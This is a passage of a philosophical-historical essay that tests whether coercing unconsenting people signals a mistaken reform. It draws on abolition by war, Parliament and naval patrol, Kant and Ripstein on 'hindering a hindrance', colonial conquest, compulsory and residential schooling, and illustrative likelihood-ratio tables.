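*New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) puts the death toll at 698,000, with a plausible range of about 647,000 to 749,000. The traditional figure was 618,000, and a 2011 estimate was about 750,000. The researchers compared the gap between men's and women's death rates in the 1860s with the gap in the peaceful decades before and after. This method misses deaths that struck both sexes equally, and the only Black deaths in the total are those of 36,000 Union soldiers. Many freed people died of disease in crowded refugee camps, so the true toll is probably higher. Even on the published figure, roughly one person died for every six who were freed.

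The war killed about 13 percent of white men of military age in the core Confederate states, compared with 5 percent in the North. In most Confederate states, it killed between a fifth and a third of the white men who were 15 to 34 when it began.

Both governments conscripted soldiers, the Confederacy from 1862 and the Union from March 1863. A drafted Northerner could hire a substitute or pay $300, so the compulsion fell mostly on men who could afford neither. When the draft began in New York that July, white mobs rioted, lynching Black men and burning down an orphanage for Black children. More than a hundred people died. General William Sherman estimated that his army did $100 million worth of damage in Georgia on its march to the sea. He thought about a fifth of this had helped the army and called the rest "simple waste and destruction".

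About 179,000 Black men served in the Union army, a tenth of its soldiers, and another 19,000 in the navy, according to the US National Archives. Most of them had been slaves. The army paid them $10 a month and white soldiers $13, and it punished them "as if they were slaves", according to Macmillan's *The War of Black Liberation*.

The Civil War is a problem for the warning sign even if it did not begin as a moral reform program, because it ended as the forcible abolition of slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks that abolition was an error. Lincoln went to war to hold the Union together, and he made emancipation a war aim only in the second year. But the Southern states had seceded to protect slavery, and from 1863 Union armies freed people wherever they advanced. Under pressure from Washington, the defeated states then ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout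 the country.

### Other ways out of slavery

Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves. They numbered nearly half a million when the revolt began in August 1791, and France accepted abolition in 1794. Napoleon later sent an army to retake the colony, but the former slaves defeated it and declared independence in 1804. The war may have killed 200,000 Black and mixed-race people, as well as tens of thousands of European soldiers, many of whom died of yellow fever. Haiti's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the massacre of most of the remaining French residents, perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people, including children.

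The Haitian Revolution is an odd case for the warning sign, because the people using force were the ones who had had no say. Even after emancipation, Toussaint Louverture, who governed the colony before Napoleon's invasion, used soldiers to keep former slaves working on the plantations.

Britain ended slavery in its West Indian colonies through an act of Parliament in 1833, which looks much gentler than war. According to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024), West Indian slaveholders collectively received £20 million, or 40 percent of that year's government spending. The people they had enslaved got nothing. Children under six became free when the act came into force in 1834, but everyone else had to keep working for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six years. IALS (2021), a London legal research institute, reproduces the act's full title,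 which promised compensation for "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves".

Apprentices did gain some protection. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* explains that employers could not separate families or remove anyone from a colony, and that apprentices could buy their release even if the employer objected. The system ended early, on 1 August 1838. Still, according to Bennett and Dawkins, 800,000 people had to work off the remaining £27 million of their supposed value through unpaid labor. By that accounting, the owners received £47 million in money and labor, 57 percent of it from the people they had enslaved.

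The British method still involved coercion. It obtained the owners' cooperation by coercing the freed people for another four years and taxing a population that mostly couldn't vote. Violence also helped bring about the act. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans had rebelled at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them.

Britain was already using force against the slave trade at sea. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* reports that the navy's West Africa Squadron, with up to 36 ships and more than 4,000 men at its peak, released nearly 200,000 people over some sixty years. Slavers put an estimated 3.2 million people on ships in that time, so the patrols released about 6 percent of them. At least 1,845 men of the squadron died between 1825 and 1861, mostly of tropical fevers. The navy achieved more than the number released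 suggests, because force also put pressure on governments. After British warships entered Brazilian harbors in 1850 and destroyed slave ships there, Brazil suppressed its slave imports. But the people the navy rescued rarely got real freedom. Officials apprenticed many of them to employers, enlisted others as soldiers, and shipped thousands to the West Indies as indentured laborers.

None of these routes gives the warning sign a clean example of abolition without coercion. They differ mainly in who bore it.

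### Hindering a hindrance

The most promising defense of the warning sign is that slavery was itself coercion on an enormous scale, so force that stopped it should not count in the same way as force used on people who were leaving others alone. Kant gave the philosophical version of this defense in a work published in 1797 and translated as *The Science of Right*. He argued that any wrong hinders someone's freedom, and that compulsion normally does too. But compulsion that blocks a wrong is "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom", and so is consistent with everyone being free under the same laws.

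Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, explains that for Kant a person is free when no one else gets to decide what purposes they will pursue. On this view, a slave with a kind master and plenty of choices is as unfree as any other slave, because the master can withdraw each choice at will. Slaveholders' claims that their slaves were happy are therefore irrelevant to whether they were free.

Ripstein also explains why the slaveholder's refusal doesn't matter. Consent makes a difference only where an act would be wrong without it. I need your permission to eat at your table, but you don't need mine to take back your coat, even if I honestly believe the coat is my own. A slaveholder who objects to emancipation is in the position of the person wearing someone else's coat. Ripstein adds that anyone who uses another person without consent must hand over whatever they gained by it. By that standard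 the British government paid the wrong people in 1833. (This is a moralized baseline, with the drawbacks that such baselines always have.)

Kant denied that everyone may enforce their own idea of justice. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) explains that, for Kant, even people who agree on the principles and act in good faith will apply them differently, so when one side enforces its view, the other side experiences only someone else's will. This is one of the defects of life without a public authority, and only a state with common laws and courts can cure it. The argument creates a difficulty for American abolition, because before the war the common laws and courts favored slaveholders. Congress had required Northerners to help return people who escaped slavery, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens.

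Kant himself never made the argument against slaveholders. Lu-Adler (2024), in *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right*, finds no place where he condemned Atlantic slavery as an institution, although he knew about the British campaign against the slave trade. She thinks his theory made it hard to do so, because it treats enforceable rights as claims between citizens, and the law of the time treated slaves as goods. Lu-Adler reports that Pauline Kleingeld, by contrast, finds strong criticism of slavery in his writings of the 1790s, and Black Central Europe's *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism* takes a similar view.

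The principle can be sound even if Kant, who devised it, failed to apply it. But if Lu-Adler is right, his failure is a warning that others may misapply it too. Anyone deciding whose freedom a practice hinders has to count the people whom the law doesn't recognize, and Kant had trouble doing that even with slavery in plain view. His French contemporary Louis de Jaucourt had already done so in 1765, arguing that a slave keeps a natural right to freedom everywhere, whatever the civil law says.

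### Conscripts, civilians and Southerners without slaves

Force against slaveholders is easier to justify than conscription. A young laborer whom the Union drafted in 1863 was not hindering anyone's freedom, yet he could go to prison for refusing to fight.

Kant allowed a state to demand military service only if citizens had consented, through their representatives, to that particular war. The Union had a reasonable claim to such consent. Congress passed the draft, and voters reelected Lincoln in 1864 with emancipation clearly at stake. Soldiers supported him by more than three to one where states counted their votes separately. But men became liable to the draft at 20 and could not vote until 21, and most Northern states did not let Black men vote at all. In May 1862, Union soldiers on the Sea Islands of South Carolina rounded up newly freed Black men at gunpoint to fill a regiment. The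 principle that force may be used to stop interference with freedom does not justify such conscription by itself. Justifying it also requires the premise that people owe their labor and perhaps their lives to the rescue of others, which is much more controversial than the right to take back a stolen coat.

Only about 31 percent of free families in the Confederate states owned slaves. The reply covers Southerners without slaves while they were soldiers, since a man fighting a Union army was helping to keep people enslaved whatever his reasons for fighting. Many poor white men had also served on the patrols that caught runaways. Much of the coercion these men suffered came from their own government, which drafted them while exempting one white man on each plantation with twenty or more slaves.

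The reply doesn't cover their families. Kant's rules for war forbid plundering individuals, because the state makes the war, not the people under it. An army may requisition what it needs, but it should give receipts so that the burden can be shared fairly afterwards. Sherman's orders for the march through Georgia told foraging parties that they could give written certificates of what they took, "but no receipts". Someone who defends the war on Kant's principle therefore has to admit that parts of the campaign broke his rules, or justify those parts another way, such as by arguing that the destruction shortened the war. That argument may be right, but it weighs harms against benefits, as Ehrlich's defense of compulsory sterilization did.

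What enslaved people did is better evidence for the war. As many as half a million of them fled to Union lines, often at great risk, and many of the men then enlisted. They had no vote, but they could choose a side for the first time. Soviet peasants supplied the same kind of evidence against collectivization when they walked out of the collective farms in 1930.

### Garrison and Brown

American abolitionists argued about force for thirty years before the Civil War. William Lloyd Garrison, the editor of the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator*, helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833. The society wanted slavery to end immediately, but its founding *Declaration of Sentiments* (Teaching American History) committed it to nonviolence and moral persuasion.

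Garrison went further in 1838, when he wrote most of a declaration for a peace convention in Boston. The *Declaration of Sentiments Adopted by the Peace Convention*, reprinted by Teaching American History, rejected all war, including defensive war. Its signers would not sue anyone, hold any office that required them to "compel men to do right, on pain of imprisonment or death", or vote for others to hold such an office. They reasoned that if one man may use a dagger to defend his rights, a nation may use cannon, so the only safe course was to reject force from the start. They also claimed that history proves physical coercion "is not adapted to moral regeneration".

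The declaration turned the warning sign into an absolute rule, and events of the next two decades counted against it. It cited the "triumphant progress" of abolition as proof that persuasion worked, but the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 2.5 million in 1840 to almost 4 million in 1860. Persuasion needs an audience, and slaveholders had denied abolitionists one in the South. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned antislavery mail, and Southern states made it a crime to circulate such writings. Garrison's method did win over many Northerners, though, and without them Lincoln could hardly have been elected or kept an army in the field.

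John Brown thought slavery was already a war against the enslaved, and that anyone could join their side. In 1856 he and his followers took five proslavery settlers from their cabins in Kansas at night and killed them. In October 1859 he led a raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to arm slaves and start a wider revolt. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railroad porter. Virginia hanged Brown that December.

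The raid led Garrison to abandon his pacifism, according to Salem Press' *Declaration of Sentiments of the American Anti-Slavery Convention*, and once the war began he demanded that the government free all slaves by force of arms. His change of mind is understandable, but Brown's career shows that the principle of hindering a hindrance rules out little by itself. Brown answered to no public authority and decided for himself who was an oppressor. None of the five men he had killed in Kansas owned slaves, though several had been active on the proslavery side. Although Brown was right about slavery when the Supreme Court was wrong, his raid still killed Shepherd.

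### Antislavery as a reason for conquest

European governments later used the same principle to justify taking over much of Africa. Lagos is an early example. In 1851 the Royal Navy bombarded the town and replaced its ruler with a rival who promised to end the slave trade. Britain annexed the town in 1861.

The title of the treaty that came out of the Berlin conference of 1884–85, in University of Oregon's *General Act Of The Conference At Berlin*, lists the slave trade alongside "Rules For Future Occupation" of the African coast. A second conference, in Brussels, produced a treaty in July 1890 whose text is in US Statutes at Large's *General Act for the repression of the African slave trade*. The preamble declares a firm intention to end "the crimes and devastations" of the traffic and to protect Africa's peoples. Article I then lists the most effective means:

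- colonial administration, including courts, religious services and armed forces
- "strongly occupied stations" in the interior
- roads and railways to the coast
- steamboats, with fortified posts on the lakes and rivers
- telegraph lines
- mobile columns of troops
- limits on importing modern firearms wherever the slave trade operated

The stations also had to teach Africans farming and trades, "raise them to civilization" and protect commercial enterprises. This list is close to what a government would need to conquer the interior, and the limits on firearms made it harder for people there to resist.

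Seventeen powers took part. Apart from the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium ruled, Zanzibar was the only one from Africa south of the Sahara. Its sultan's two representatives, Sir John Kirk and William Göhring, also represented Britain and Germany. *Brussels Anti-Slavery Conference 1889–90*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that governments gave lip service to humanitarian goals to legitimize their imperial aims.

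Slave raiders really did kill and enslave a great many people. Leopold's army fought a war against slave traders in the eastern Congo from 1892 to 1894, so he could claim with some truth to be hindering a hindrance to freedom, though a few years earlier he had made Tippu Tip, the best-known of those traders, a provincial governor. Meanwhile his officials were forcing villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men delivered their quotas. Soldiers shot people in villages that fell short and cut off hands to account for the cartridges they had used. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths vary enormously, with some as high as ten million. International protest forced Leopold to hand the colony to the Belgian state in 1908.

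Kant had already rejected this kind of justification. He considered the argument that seizing land by force serves the good of the world, for example by civilizing the people who live there, and replied that such purposes "cannot wash out the stain of injustice in the means employed". His principle allows force that blocks a wrong, but it gives the rescuer no right to govern the people he has rescued or to put them to work.

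### The version that survives

The warning sign gets the central case right if it is narrowed to reforms that coerce unconsenting people *who are not themselves coercing anyone*. It then applies to sterilizing Carrie Buck, driving peasants into collective farms and making Congolese villagers gather rubber, but not to forcing slaveholders to free their slaves.

The narrower sign also applies to parts of a reform, including British apprenticeship, the massacre of 1804, the forced enlistment of people rescued at sea, Sherman's treatment of Georgia's farms, and the Union draft. Most people would now call nearly all of these wrong, or at least regrettable, while approving of the abolition they were part of. The main exception is the Union draft, which few people today consider an error.

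This makes the sign harder to read, because an observer must decide who is coercing whom as well as notice the coercion. The people running a coercive program usually have an answer ready. Stalin's officials called kulaks exploiters of the poor, eugenicists said that society was defending itself, and slaveholders thought that the abolitionists were the aggressors.

Such claims are easier to check by asking two questions. The first is what happens to the supposed victims if they leave. A slave who left faced patrols, dogs and a whipping, whereas a hired hand who left a kulak's farm lost a wage. The second is whether the people being rescued can refuse the rescuer. Leopold's subjects could not, and Britain's apprentices could only if they had the money to buy their way out. People could have answered both questions at the time, but they would have needed witnesses from inside the practice,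 and in 1860 most Southern states barred Black people from testifying against white people.

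## Does compulsory schooling refute the warning sign?

If the warning sign is narrowed to coercion of people who are coercing no one, it no longer applies to abolition, but it still applies to compulsory schooling. Schoolchildren coerce nobody, can't vote, and aren't asked whether they want to go to school, and in most countries the law makes them attend for about ten years. Yet hardly anyone thinks this is a moral error.

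One could reply that the law mainly coerces parents, who pay the fines, and that some parents were holding their children back. If a father sent his nine-year-old to work in a mill, a law that stopped him was, in Kant's sense, hindering a hindrance to freedom. But this reply doesn't cover parents who taught their children at home or needed them for the harvest, and it doesn't justify coercing a child who simply hates school.

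A better reply is that an adult has to decide how a seven-year-old spends the day, and if the state doesn't, a parent will. The child's lack of consent counts against both arrangements, so it can't be an objection to school in particular. Mill, who excluded children from the harm principle, wanted the state to examine every child and fine fathers whose children failed. But he opposed a general system of state schools, which he called "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another".

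### Most children were already in school

In 1717 the king of Prussia ordered parents to send their children to school wherever there was one, and regulations of 1763 set the ages at roughly five to thirteen. Enforcement was poor for decades. Massachusetts passed the first American state law compelling attendance in 1852, but it required only twelve weeks of school a year, six of them in a row, for children from eight to fourteen. Mississippi was the last state to follow, in 1918. In England, an act of 1870 let locally elected school boards compel attendance, and an act of 1880 made attendance compulsory everywhere for children from five to ten.

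By then most English children were getting some schooling. A royal commission estimated in 1861 that about 2.5 million of the 2.65 million children who should have been enrolled in a school were. Enrolment doesn't show how often a child attended, and W. E. Forster, who took the 1870 bill through the Commons, was much gloomier. He said that a quarter of the 80,000 children in Liverpool who needed an elementary education attended no school, and that at least another quarter attended schools that taught them nothing worth having. Even on his figures, up to half the children in a poor port city were in tolerable schools before the law compelled anyone to attend.

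The economists William Landes and Lewis Solmon found something similar in the United States. States with attendance laws in 1880 had higher enrollment than other states, but their enrollment was already higher before they passed the laws. In *Do Schooling Laws Matter?*, Clay, Lingwall and Stephens (2012) note that earlier research found little effect, but they conclude that the laws from 1880 to 1927 did raise enrollment and attendance.

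A supporter of the warning sign can fairly say that free schools and persuasion did most of the good. But the laws were meant for the children persuasion hadn't reached, and the case for compulsion depends on what it did for them.

### What the extra schooling was worth

People who stay in school are often richer or keener to begin with, so comparing them with people who left doesn't isolate the effect of schooling. Economists have instead looked for chance differences that made some people stay longer than others. In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?* (1991), Angrist and Krueger used birthdays. A boy born in January 1930 and a boy born that December would typically have started school in the same September, when the first was almost a year older. Each could leave when he turned sixteen, so the January boy could leave with almost a year less schooling.

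Few boys left school as soon as the law allowed, so the average difference in schooling was small. Among men born in the 1930s, those with birthdays from January to March had about 0.11 fewer years of schooling than the rest and earned about 1.1 percent less a week. If schooling explains the whole gap in pay, a full year of it raised weekly pay by about 10 percent. Angrist and Krueger estimated that the laws kept roughly a quarter of potential dropouts in school and that these pupils gained substantially from staying.

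The calculation works only if a man's birthday affects his pay solely through schooling. Bound and Jaeger (1996), in *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument in Wage Equations*, argue that the link between birthdays and earnings is too strong for attendance laws to explain fully. In later generations, the link between birthdays and schooling weakened, but the link with earnings did not. This may be partly because American babies born in winter are more likely to have young mothers with little education.

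Britain provided a cleaner test in 1947, when it raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. The change kept almost half of all 14-year-olds in school for another year, according to *Estimating Average and Local Average Treatment Effects of Education when Compulsory Schooling Laws Really Matter* (Oreopoulos, 2006). Oreopoulos compared people who turned 14 just before the change with those who turned 14 just after, since the two groups should have been alike in most other ways. Early estimates from this reform put the gain in earnings as high as 15 percent. Later estimates from employers' pay records, which are more accurate than the surveys used earlier, were 4 to 7 percent for men and no gain for women. *The compelling effects of compulsory schooling*, also by Oreopoulos, found that Canada's compulsory schooling laws substantially raised adult incomes and reduced unemployment.

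Much of the other American evidence comes from comparing states that tightened their laws at different times. This assumes that people's prospects would otherwise have changed at the same pace everywhere. But if Southern schools were improving faster than Northern ones while Southern states were tightening their laws, younger Southerners would stay in school longer and earn more. Researchers would then attribute all of the improvement to the laws. *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling* (Stephens and Yang, 2014) removed this assumption by letting the effect of a person's birth year differ between regions. The apparent benefits for wages, unemployment and divorce were no longer statistically significant, and many of the estimates changed sign.

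The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of public spending on education, went too far when he called Stephens and Yang's paper a "crushing critique" of this whole line of research, because the British results don't depend on American regional trends. But Stephens and Yang say their estimates are comparable to a growing body of international evidence (quoted in Econlib 2014). For example, economists who studied the extra compulsory year that West German states introduced after the war found no gain in wages.

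Evidence from the full 1940 census is more favorable to the first wave of American laws. Even after allowing for regional trends, those laws led more boys to finish six, seven or eight years of school. Each extra year raised the earnings of native-born white men by roughly 6 to 8 percent.

Almost all of this evidence concerns an extra year or so of school for pupils who could already read. We can learn little from it about what would happen to children who never went to school, for whom the case for compulsion is much stronger. The case is weakest for fifteen-year-olds, because the measured benefit is doubtful and they are better able than small children to give a considered refusal.

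### Residential schools

Canada and the United States also imposed compulsory schooling on Indigenous children, with the stated purpose of changing who the children were. American officials wanted the "complete isolation of the Indian child from his savage antecedents", a phrase that a Supreme Court justice quoted in 2023.

The Hopi of Arizona faced an extreme form of this system. The US Interior Department's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II* (Newland, 2024) recounts that soldiers entered Hopi villages in December 1890 and took 104 children to a boarding school. When the Hopi refused to send more children, two cavalry companies arrested nineteen of their leaders in November 1894. The government held them on Alcatraz Island until September 1895. Elsewhere, an 1893 law let officials withhold food rations from parents who kept their children at home.

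The department identified 417 federal boarding schools that operated between 1819 and 1969, about half of them run by religious organizations. By 1926 more than 60,000 children were in boarding schools, over 80 percent of school-age Indigenous children, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died in Federal Indian Boarding Schools*.

In Canada, governments and churches forced 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools between 1857 and 1996, as Passafiume (2026) reports in *Canadians mark fifth annual National Day for Truth and Reconciliation*. A 1920 amendment to the Indian Act let officials compel children aged seven to fifteen to attend, and parents who resisted risked a fine or jail.

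The best account of the deaths in Canada is *Canada's Residential Schools* (2015), by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada. The commission found records of 3,201 deaths, or about one child in 47. For almost a third of them, neither the government nor the school had written down the child's name. Tuberculosis was the most common recorded cause. In the early 1940s, residential school pupils died at 4.9 times the rate of Canadian schoolchildren in general, and in the 1960s they were still dying at twice the general rate.

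That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schools, because tuberculosis was also common on the reserves. But the commission blames the government for deaths that better schools would have prevented. It concludes that officials never set adequate health and safety standards, largely because they wanted to keep costs down. Twelve children died in a fire at the Cross Lake school in 1930, partly because the building had too few fire escapes.

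Later counts are higher in both countries. Indigenous Watchdog's *National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation* gives 4,037 names for one later version of the Canadian register. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation announced another 1,143 names in *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025). Murray Sinclair, who chaired the commission, thought 6,000 was closer to the truth, according to the University of Alberta's *A few facts and findings from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (2017). Many deaths will never appear in any count, because schools often sent dying children home and the government destroyed 200,000 Indian Affairs files between 1936 and 1944.

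For the United States, Newland counts at least 973 deaths. Five months later, the *Washington Post* documented 3,104 between 1828 and 1970, in an investigation excerpted on the history website Bunk. Pember, reporting on the findings, writes that many historians think the real number is far greater. There is no reliable death rate because nobody knows how many children attended. The Interior Department could name only 18,624 of them, far fewer than were in the schools in 1926 alone.

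### Who could say no to a school

Ordinary compulsory schooling and the residential schools both coerced children who had not consented and were not coercing anyone, so the warning sign applies equally to both. Someone who relied on it alone would have been right about the residential schools but, on the usual view, wrong about ordinary compulsory schooling. The warning sign is a claim about odds, so this false alarm doesn't refute it. But the false alarm is serious, because compulsory schooling affects far more people than almost any other reform, and something besides coercion must distinguish the two kinds of schooling.

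In distinguishing compulsory schooling from Canada's residential schools, whether the rule applied to everyone seems to matter less than whether the people who made it wanted the same thing for their own children. British Members of Parliament who voted for the 1880 act paid a good deal to have their own sons taught, whereas nobody in the Canadian cabinet was trying to get a son into the residential school at Cross Lake. The Massachusetts law did apply to every family in the state, while the residential schools took the children of particular peoples. But in practice, attendance officers everywhere spent their time on the poor, since rich children already had schools or tutors.

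English parents also had far more power over the schools than First Nations parents in Canada. English ratepayers, including women who paid rates in their own names, elected the school boards and could vote them out. Until 1960, most First Nations people in Canada could not vote in federal elections without giving up their legal status, and from 1927 to 1951 the Indian Act made it a crime to raise money for a tribal land claim without official permission.

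Indigenous parents often wanted schools. Newland lists 127 treaties with American tribes that mention education or boarding schools. Many tribes signed under pressure, so the treaties are poor evidence of consent. But the Hopi men imprisoned at Alcatraz had refused to send their children away, which is different from opposing their learning to read.

When a child goes home at night, a parent can see bruises or hear a cough, and can complain the next morning. At the residential schools, parents might not even learn that a child was ill. From 1935, Canadian policy required an inquiry into each death, run by the local Indian agent, the principal and the doctor who had treated the child. Like the people who conducted Carrie Buck's hearing, they had reason to want a particular answer. Parents had the right to attend, but the inquiry would wait no more than 72 hours for them, and the government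 refused to pay their fares, though they often lived in very remote places.

Still, sleeping at home was not enough to protect children. Canada also ran day schools for Indigenous children, and so many former pupils reported abuse that the government settled a class action with them in 2019. English boarding schools beat and underfed the sons of the rich for generations, but their parents had picked the school and could take them away. A real choice of school probably protects children better than any rule about where they sleep.

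American courts began protecting that choice fairly late. In November 1922, Oregon's voters approved a law requiring nearly every child from eight to sixteen to attend a public school. Hostility to Catholics and immigrants drove much of the campaign, and the governor's lawyers defended the law as protection against Bolshevism. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the US Supreme Court struck it down before it took effect. The court held that a state may require schooling but has no general power "to standardize its children" by making them all learn from public teachers.

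The plaintiffs, an order of nuns and a military academy, sued to protect their schools as businesses. No child or parent was a party to the case. The same nine justices decided Buck's case two years later, and eight of them voted to let Virginia sterilize her.

The court went further in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required school until sixteen and had fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping children of fourteen and fifteen at home after eighth grade. The Amish, a Christian farming community who live apart from modern society, accepted elementary school because children need to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They thought high school would draw their children away from the faith. An expert witness predicted that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the community. The court exempted them, noting that their children learned farming and housekeeping at home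 and that the Amish had a long record of supporting themselves. It also said that a parent whose objections were philosophical rather than religious, like Henry David Thoreau's, could not claim the same exemption.

Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because the court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and mostly ignored the children's. Frieda Yoder, one of the three children, had testified about her own views, and Douglas agreed with the result for her. The other two had not testified, as Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, a site on landmark cases, explains. Douglas thought a child who might want to be a pianist or an astronaut should be heard before the state let the parents decide.

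He was right that parental choice is a poor substitute for the child's consent. Parents can be mistaken or selfish, and some parents in the mill towns were both. But a court can ask a fifteen-year-old directly, and for younger children a parent is usually the best representative available. The residential schools worked by removing parents from that role.

### What adults say about it later

Perhaps children can consent to compulsory schooling afterwards. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it. He called this future-oriented consent. It is an appealing defense of compulsory schooling because most adults seem glad that someone made them learn to read, and they make their own children go to school.

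But schooling shapes the adult who later judges it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg raised this problem in a 1980 essay on a child's right to an open future. If an upbringing succeeds in forming someone's values, that person will probably approve of it, whatever it was, so thoroughly effective indoctrination would get the highest approval.

The Amish show how little approval can prove. Around 85 percent of Amish children choose to join the church as adults, which means endorsing a way of life in which school ends at about fourteen. Most other Americans are glad they stayed longer. Each group approves of the schooling it had, so at least one of these verdicts must owe something to the upbringing. (Leaving the Amish is also costly for someone with an eighth-grade education, so some of the 85 percent may have stayed for lack of alternatives.)

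The views of people who left school early are better evidence, because extra schooling can't have produced them. In a 2006 American survey of 467 young people who had dropped out of high school, 74 percent said they would stay if they could do it again. This supports the idea that teenagers who want to leave often misjudge their own interests. The survey isn't conclusive, because its sample wasn't random and some respondents may have regretted only the missing diploma, which employers demand partly because nearly everyone else has one.

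Residential schools should have done well on a test of later approval, since they had children for years, cut them off from their families and punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Some former pupils speak warmly of a teacher or a skill they learned. But former pupils in Canada filed 37,951 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse, and they led the campaign that won a settlement and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. When people reject an upbringing that was designed to make them approve of it, their rejection is strong evidence against it, much stronger than their approval would have been in its favor.

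Although later approval can't replace consent, later rejection can show that the adults who claimed to act for a child were wrong. But that rejection can come very late. Canada's commission reported almost twenty years after the last residential school closed, and by then most of the children who died had been dead for more than seventy years.

Other evidence was available much sooner. Children ran away from residential schools, sometimes in winter, and four boys who left the Fort Albany school in Ontario in 1941 probably drowned. An appendix to the commission's report lists known and suspected arson at the schools. Running away proves little by itself, since pupils also played truant from ordinary schools. But a truant from a Liverpool board school usually went home the same day, and his parents could ask him why he had stayed away.

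## How well does coercion separate errors from corrections?

Compulsory schooling coerces unconsenting people just as the residential schools did, so the warning sign gives false alarms. Doctors use medical tests that also give false alarms, because a test is useful if it comes back positive more often in people who have the disease than in people who don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. For the warning sign, it is the share of errors that coerced unconsenting people divided by the share of corrections that did, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the sign doesn't help distinguish errors from corrections.

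These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that of every 100 reforms, 30 are errors and 70 are corrections, and that 80 percent of the errors and 40 percent of the corrections coerce unconsenting people. Then 24 errors and 28 corrections are coercive. If we know only that a reform is coercive, the chance that it is an error is 24 in 52, or about 46 percent.

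A narrower sign is force against people who are coercing no one and who have neither a voice nor a right of exit. If this sign appeared in 70 percent of errors but only 10 percent of corrections, it would appear in 21 of 30 errors and 7 of 70 corrections, so three out of four reforms that show it would be errors.

| Sign (illustrative) | Errors that show it | Corrections that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error if present | Chance of error if absent |
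| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any coercion of unconsenting people | 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% | 12.5% |
| Force on people coercing no one, without voice or exit | 70% | 10% | 7 | 75% | 12.5% |

On these numbers, the narrower sign is much stronger evidence of error than the broader one, but its absence is no more reassuring. A reform without it still has a one in eight chance of being an error, the same as a reform that coerces nobody.

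The answer also depends on how common errors are among reforms. If only 10 of every 100 reforms were errors, the narrower sign would raise the chance of error to 44 percent instead of 75. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of some serious wrong without knowing it, because most other societies have been and there are so many ways to go wrong. That argument doesn't tell us what share of reforms are errors, since a society could get 95 percent of its reforms right and still be doing something terrible.

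### Twelve reforms

In this table, voice and exit are those of the people in the third column.

| Reform | Coercion | Who bore it | Voice | Exit | Reversible? | Verdict now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sterilization in Virginia | Surgery by official order | Inmates of institutions | Almost none | None | No | Error |
| Soviet collectivization | Exile, crippling taxes, loss of land | Peasants | None | Briefly, in 1930 | Farms yes, deaths no | Error |
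| Contagious Diseases Acts | Forced examinations, prison | Women the police suspected | Little | Little | Mostly | Error |
| Residential schools | Removal of children | Indigenous families | Almost none | Almost none | No | Error |
| Prohibition | Fines and prison | Sellers and, indirectly, drinkers | Mostly yes | Some | Yes | Error |
| Irish famine relief, 1846–47 | Little | The hungry poor | Almost none | Emigration, for those who could pay | No | Error |
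| US psychiatric deinstitutionalization | Removed | Patients | Little | Gained | Partly | Mixed |
| US abolition by war | War and conscription | Mainly slaveholders and soldiers | Mostly yes | Little | No | Correction |
| Compulsory schooling | Fines, attendance officers | Children and parents | Some parents | Little for the child | Mostly | Correction |
| Smallpox vaccination in Massachusetts | $5 fine | Adults who refused | Mostly yes | Pay the fine | Law yes, vaccination no | Correction |
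| Britain's 1833 child labor ban | Fines | Mill owners, parents, children | Owners only | Some | Yes | Correction |
| England's 1967 decriminalization of sex between men | Mostly removed | Men the old law threatened | Little | Gained | Yes | Correction |

Five of the six errors involved coercion, but so did four of the five corrections. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so coercion alone is nearly useless as a warning sign on this list. The narrower sign fits four of the errors (all but Prohibition and the famine) and only one correction, compulsory schooling, which raises the ratio to about 3.3.

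That ratio changes a lot if a single case is reclassified. If parents' votes count as a voice for their children, schooling no longer shows the narrower sign, and neither does any other correction. If the 1833 ban coerced children who wanted their wages, it also counts as a correction that shows the sign, and the ratio falls to 1.7. Vaccination, Prohibition, famine relief and the closing of the asylums fit the simple pattern worst.

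### A five-dollar fine

In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused. He offered to prove that a childhood vaccination had made him suffer for a long time, and that his son had also reacted badly to a vaccination. The trial court excluded this evidence and fined him $5, a few days' pay for a laborer.

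In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic "upon the principle of self-defense, of paramount necessity". He pointed out that the government could already quarantine a healthy traveler, or draft a man and send him into combat.

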